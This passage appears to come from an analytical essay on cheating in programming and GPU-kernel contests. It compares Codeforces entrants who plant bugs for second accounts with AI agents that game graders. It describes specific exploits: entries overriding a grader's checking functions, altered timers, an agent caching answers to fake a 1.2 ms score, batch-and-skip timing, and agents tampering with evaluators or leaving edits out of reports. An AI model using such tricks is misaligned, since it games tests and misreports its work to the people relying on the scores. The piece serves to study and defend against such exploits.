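- **They were practising.** A reply to XoXoHarsh suggested that entrants were trying out the hacking system and called this harmless. Someone else objected that entering with two accounts is cheating whatever the hack earns, because the second account can test wrong solutions without cost to the first.

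Only the first of these comes from someone who admitted doing it. Someone who appears to be the accused person replied to akshar_ that the hack could not bring any reward and apologised for wasting the server's resources, but gave no motive. Some accusations may be wrong. When macaquedev accused an entrant in 2024, the entrant denied owning the second account and claimed to have noticed the odd exception in a stranger's code and hacked it first.

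Some entrants may be confused about the rules. In *Codeforces needs a Better Rules Page*, pilliamw (2026) complains that the rules are spread over five blog posts, that newcomers can't easily learn why only some hacks earn points, and that no official list of punishments seems to exist. None of the posts cited here measures how common planted bugs are.

Codeforces has one rule that directly addresses planted bugs. For a week after most contests, members of the top division can hack any solution, and each successful input becomes a permanent test for the problem. When announcing this feature, MikeMirzayanov prohibited hacks of solutions that intentionally contain a mistake, because they would fill the test sets with useless inputs. The rule applies even if the hacker had nothing to do with the mistake.

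### Code-speed contests and their graders

In other contests, entrants have attacked the grader. GPU MODE, an online community, runs competitions to write the fastest code for graphics processors (GPUs), and both people and coding agents take part. The grading code, which checks and times the entries, is public. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) offers a total of $1.1 million in prizes.

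Many of these graders loaded an entrant's Python code into the same process as their own checking functions, so the entry could replace those functions before the grader called them. In *GPU MODE Home Challenge Evaluator Audit*, josusanmartin (2026) reports submitting entries that did this to 11 leaderboards, all of which accepted them.

The auditors also found that other entrants had scores no GPU could achieve. One matrix multiplication in the tests takes about 172 billion arithmetic operations, and the leaderboard showed a time of one nanosecond. To match that time, a single GPU would have to perform about 172 billion billion operations per second. The auditors suggest that such entries had altered the timer, but don't claim to have proved it.

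An entry can also exploit a grader without altering it. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, a post written in the name of a coding agent called Twinkle, describes a case from July 2026. Twinkle was working for a human entrant, and the task was to compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of many matrices. The grader first ran each entry without a timer to check its answers, then timed it on the same matrices. Twinkle's program stored the answers from the first run and looked them up in the second.

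This took 1.2 milliseconds and briefly put the entry in first place, ahead of a runner-up at 7.1 milliseconds. Twinkle's best honest version took 29.9. The post argues that storing answers is good engineering for a service that receives the same question repeatedly, but that this contest was meant to measure the computation itself. The entry is no longer in the ranking. Twinkle proposes fixing the contest by using a new matrix for every timed call.

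Fixing a grader can distort what it measures. nataliakokoromyti's *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing* describes a grader that timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. An entry could do the work for all 15 in one combined operation and return stored results for the rest. The proposed fix timed and checked each call separately. Another contributor tried this on an honest program and saw its time rise from about 23 microseconds to 266, most of it overhead from the timing. The contributor's alternative, which checks whether an entry changes its results after returning them, gave about 27 microseconds.

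The best figures on how often this happens come from Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. Their system, KernelGuard, combines fixed rules, a check for physically impossible speeds and a language model that looks for exploits. Exploits that the model identifies with high confidence become new fixed rules. In three contests sponsored by AMD, 4,889 of 141,800 entries (3.45%) were hacked before the organisers introduced KernelGuard, and 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. There was no comparison group, so some of the fall could have other causes. The figures also don't separate entries by people from entries by agents.

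### Rules about who wrote the bug

Security contests and bounty programmes have rules that would exclude many planted bugs. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* doesn't pay anyone who wrote the faulty code or helped contribute it. Mozilla therefore doesn't have to prove that a developer introduced the bug on purpose, but the rule also excludes developers who find their own accidental bugs.

OWASP's *The Fine Print*, the rules of another security contest, allows each person to join only one team and ties the score to a single login. It also prohibits attacks on the scoring system and on other contestants' copies of the code. Entrants who break the rules can lose points or be removed from the event.

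*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) describes a contest in which teams write programs and then look for defects in each other's. The organisers use their own reference program to check each reported defect. Each defect raises the score of the team that finds it and lowers the score of the team that wrote the program, which discourages builders from planting bugs. But the contest keeps separate scores and prizes for building and breaking, so a team with no hope of a building prize could plant bugs for a friendly team to find. In the last phase, builders get points back if they show that several reports concern the same defect, which would limit the points gained from one planted bug.

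A rule in the *Faculty Development Summer Institute 2026* comes closest to prohibiting manufactured crashes. Participants in this exercise use AI agents to build an application, attack another team's and repair their own. An attack counts only if it works through the running application's interface, without editing the application's code. The agents receive separate instructions for each phase, so an agent that may edit code while building gets different rules when it attacks.

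### Human entrants and agents compared

| | Codeforces entrant | Bug-finding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the target | Writes the faulty program, as any entrant may | Edits a program that someone else supplied |
| Second identity | Needed, or a willing friend | Not needed |
| Knowledge of the rules | Accepts them on registering, but may forget or misread them | Depends on the prompt and on training |
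| Concealment | Hides who owns the second account | Leaves the edit out of its report |
| Sanctions | Lost points, disqualification or a ban | A rejected result, or a low reward during training |

The difference in the second row makes the agent's version easier to carry out. A Codeforces entrant has to create an account, get it into the right room and avoid notice, while an agent with write access only has to change a file. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents doing machine-learning work tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of their runs. Locking the evaluator stopped this completely but increased the median running time by 25–31%.

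Codeforces can't lock the target program, because writing it is the entrant's task. A clean re-run wouldn't expose the hack either, because the bug is in the original program and the secret input triggers it every time, in any environment. If S₀ is the program submitted by the second account, the hack doesn't even meet the definition of a candidate manufactured crash. The only problem is who wrote the bug, so Codeforces has to rely on rules about identity.

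The problem seen on Codeforces could arise with agents if one copy of a model wrote programs and another was rewarded for finding bugs in them. The first copy could plant a bug that the second would look for, and every crash would still occur in a clean re-run. None of the contest reports describes this, but a developer who trains models this way would need a rule like Mozilla's.

A ban can also deter a person, but an agent's behaviour changes only if its developers retrain it or change its instructions. When an agent enters a contest for someone, the organisers can penalise only the person. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* uses "cheating" only for submitters who alter the benchmark to their agent's advantage or give the agent information about specific tasks. It uses "reward hacking" for cases where an agent finds a loophole by itself, most often by looking up solutions online.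 Terminal-Bench uses another agent to check every successful run for reward hacking.

Like the people who planted bugs for no points, some agents have made changes that could not raise their score. In NIST's logs, agents edited their own copy of a target although the scored copy ran elsewhere. Both people and agents can make such attempts because they misunderstand how the scoring works.

Another difference is that the planted bugs in these Codeforces reports usually produce a wrong or missing answer rather than a crash. A crash would work too, since the site fails any program that ends with an error, but a wrong answer takes only one line. Codeforces can detect a wrong answer because the organisers' own solution supplies the right one for any valid input. A crash oracle has no such solution, so an agent that made parse_record return a wrong answer would earn nothing.
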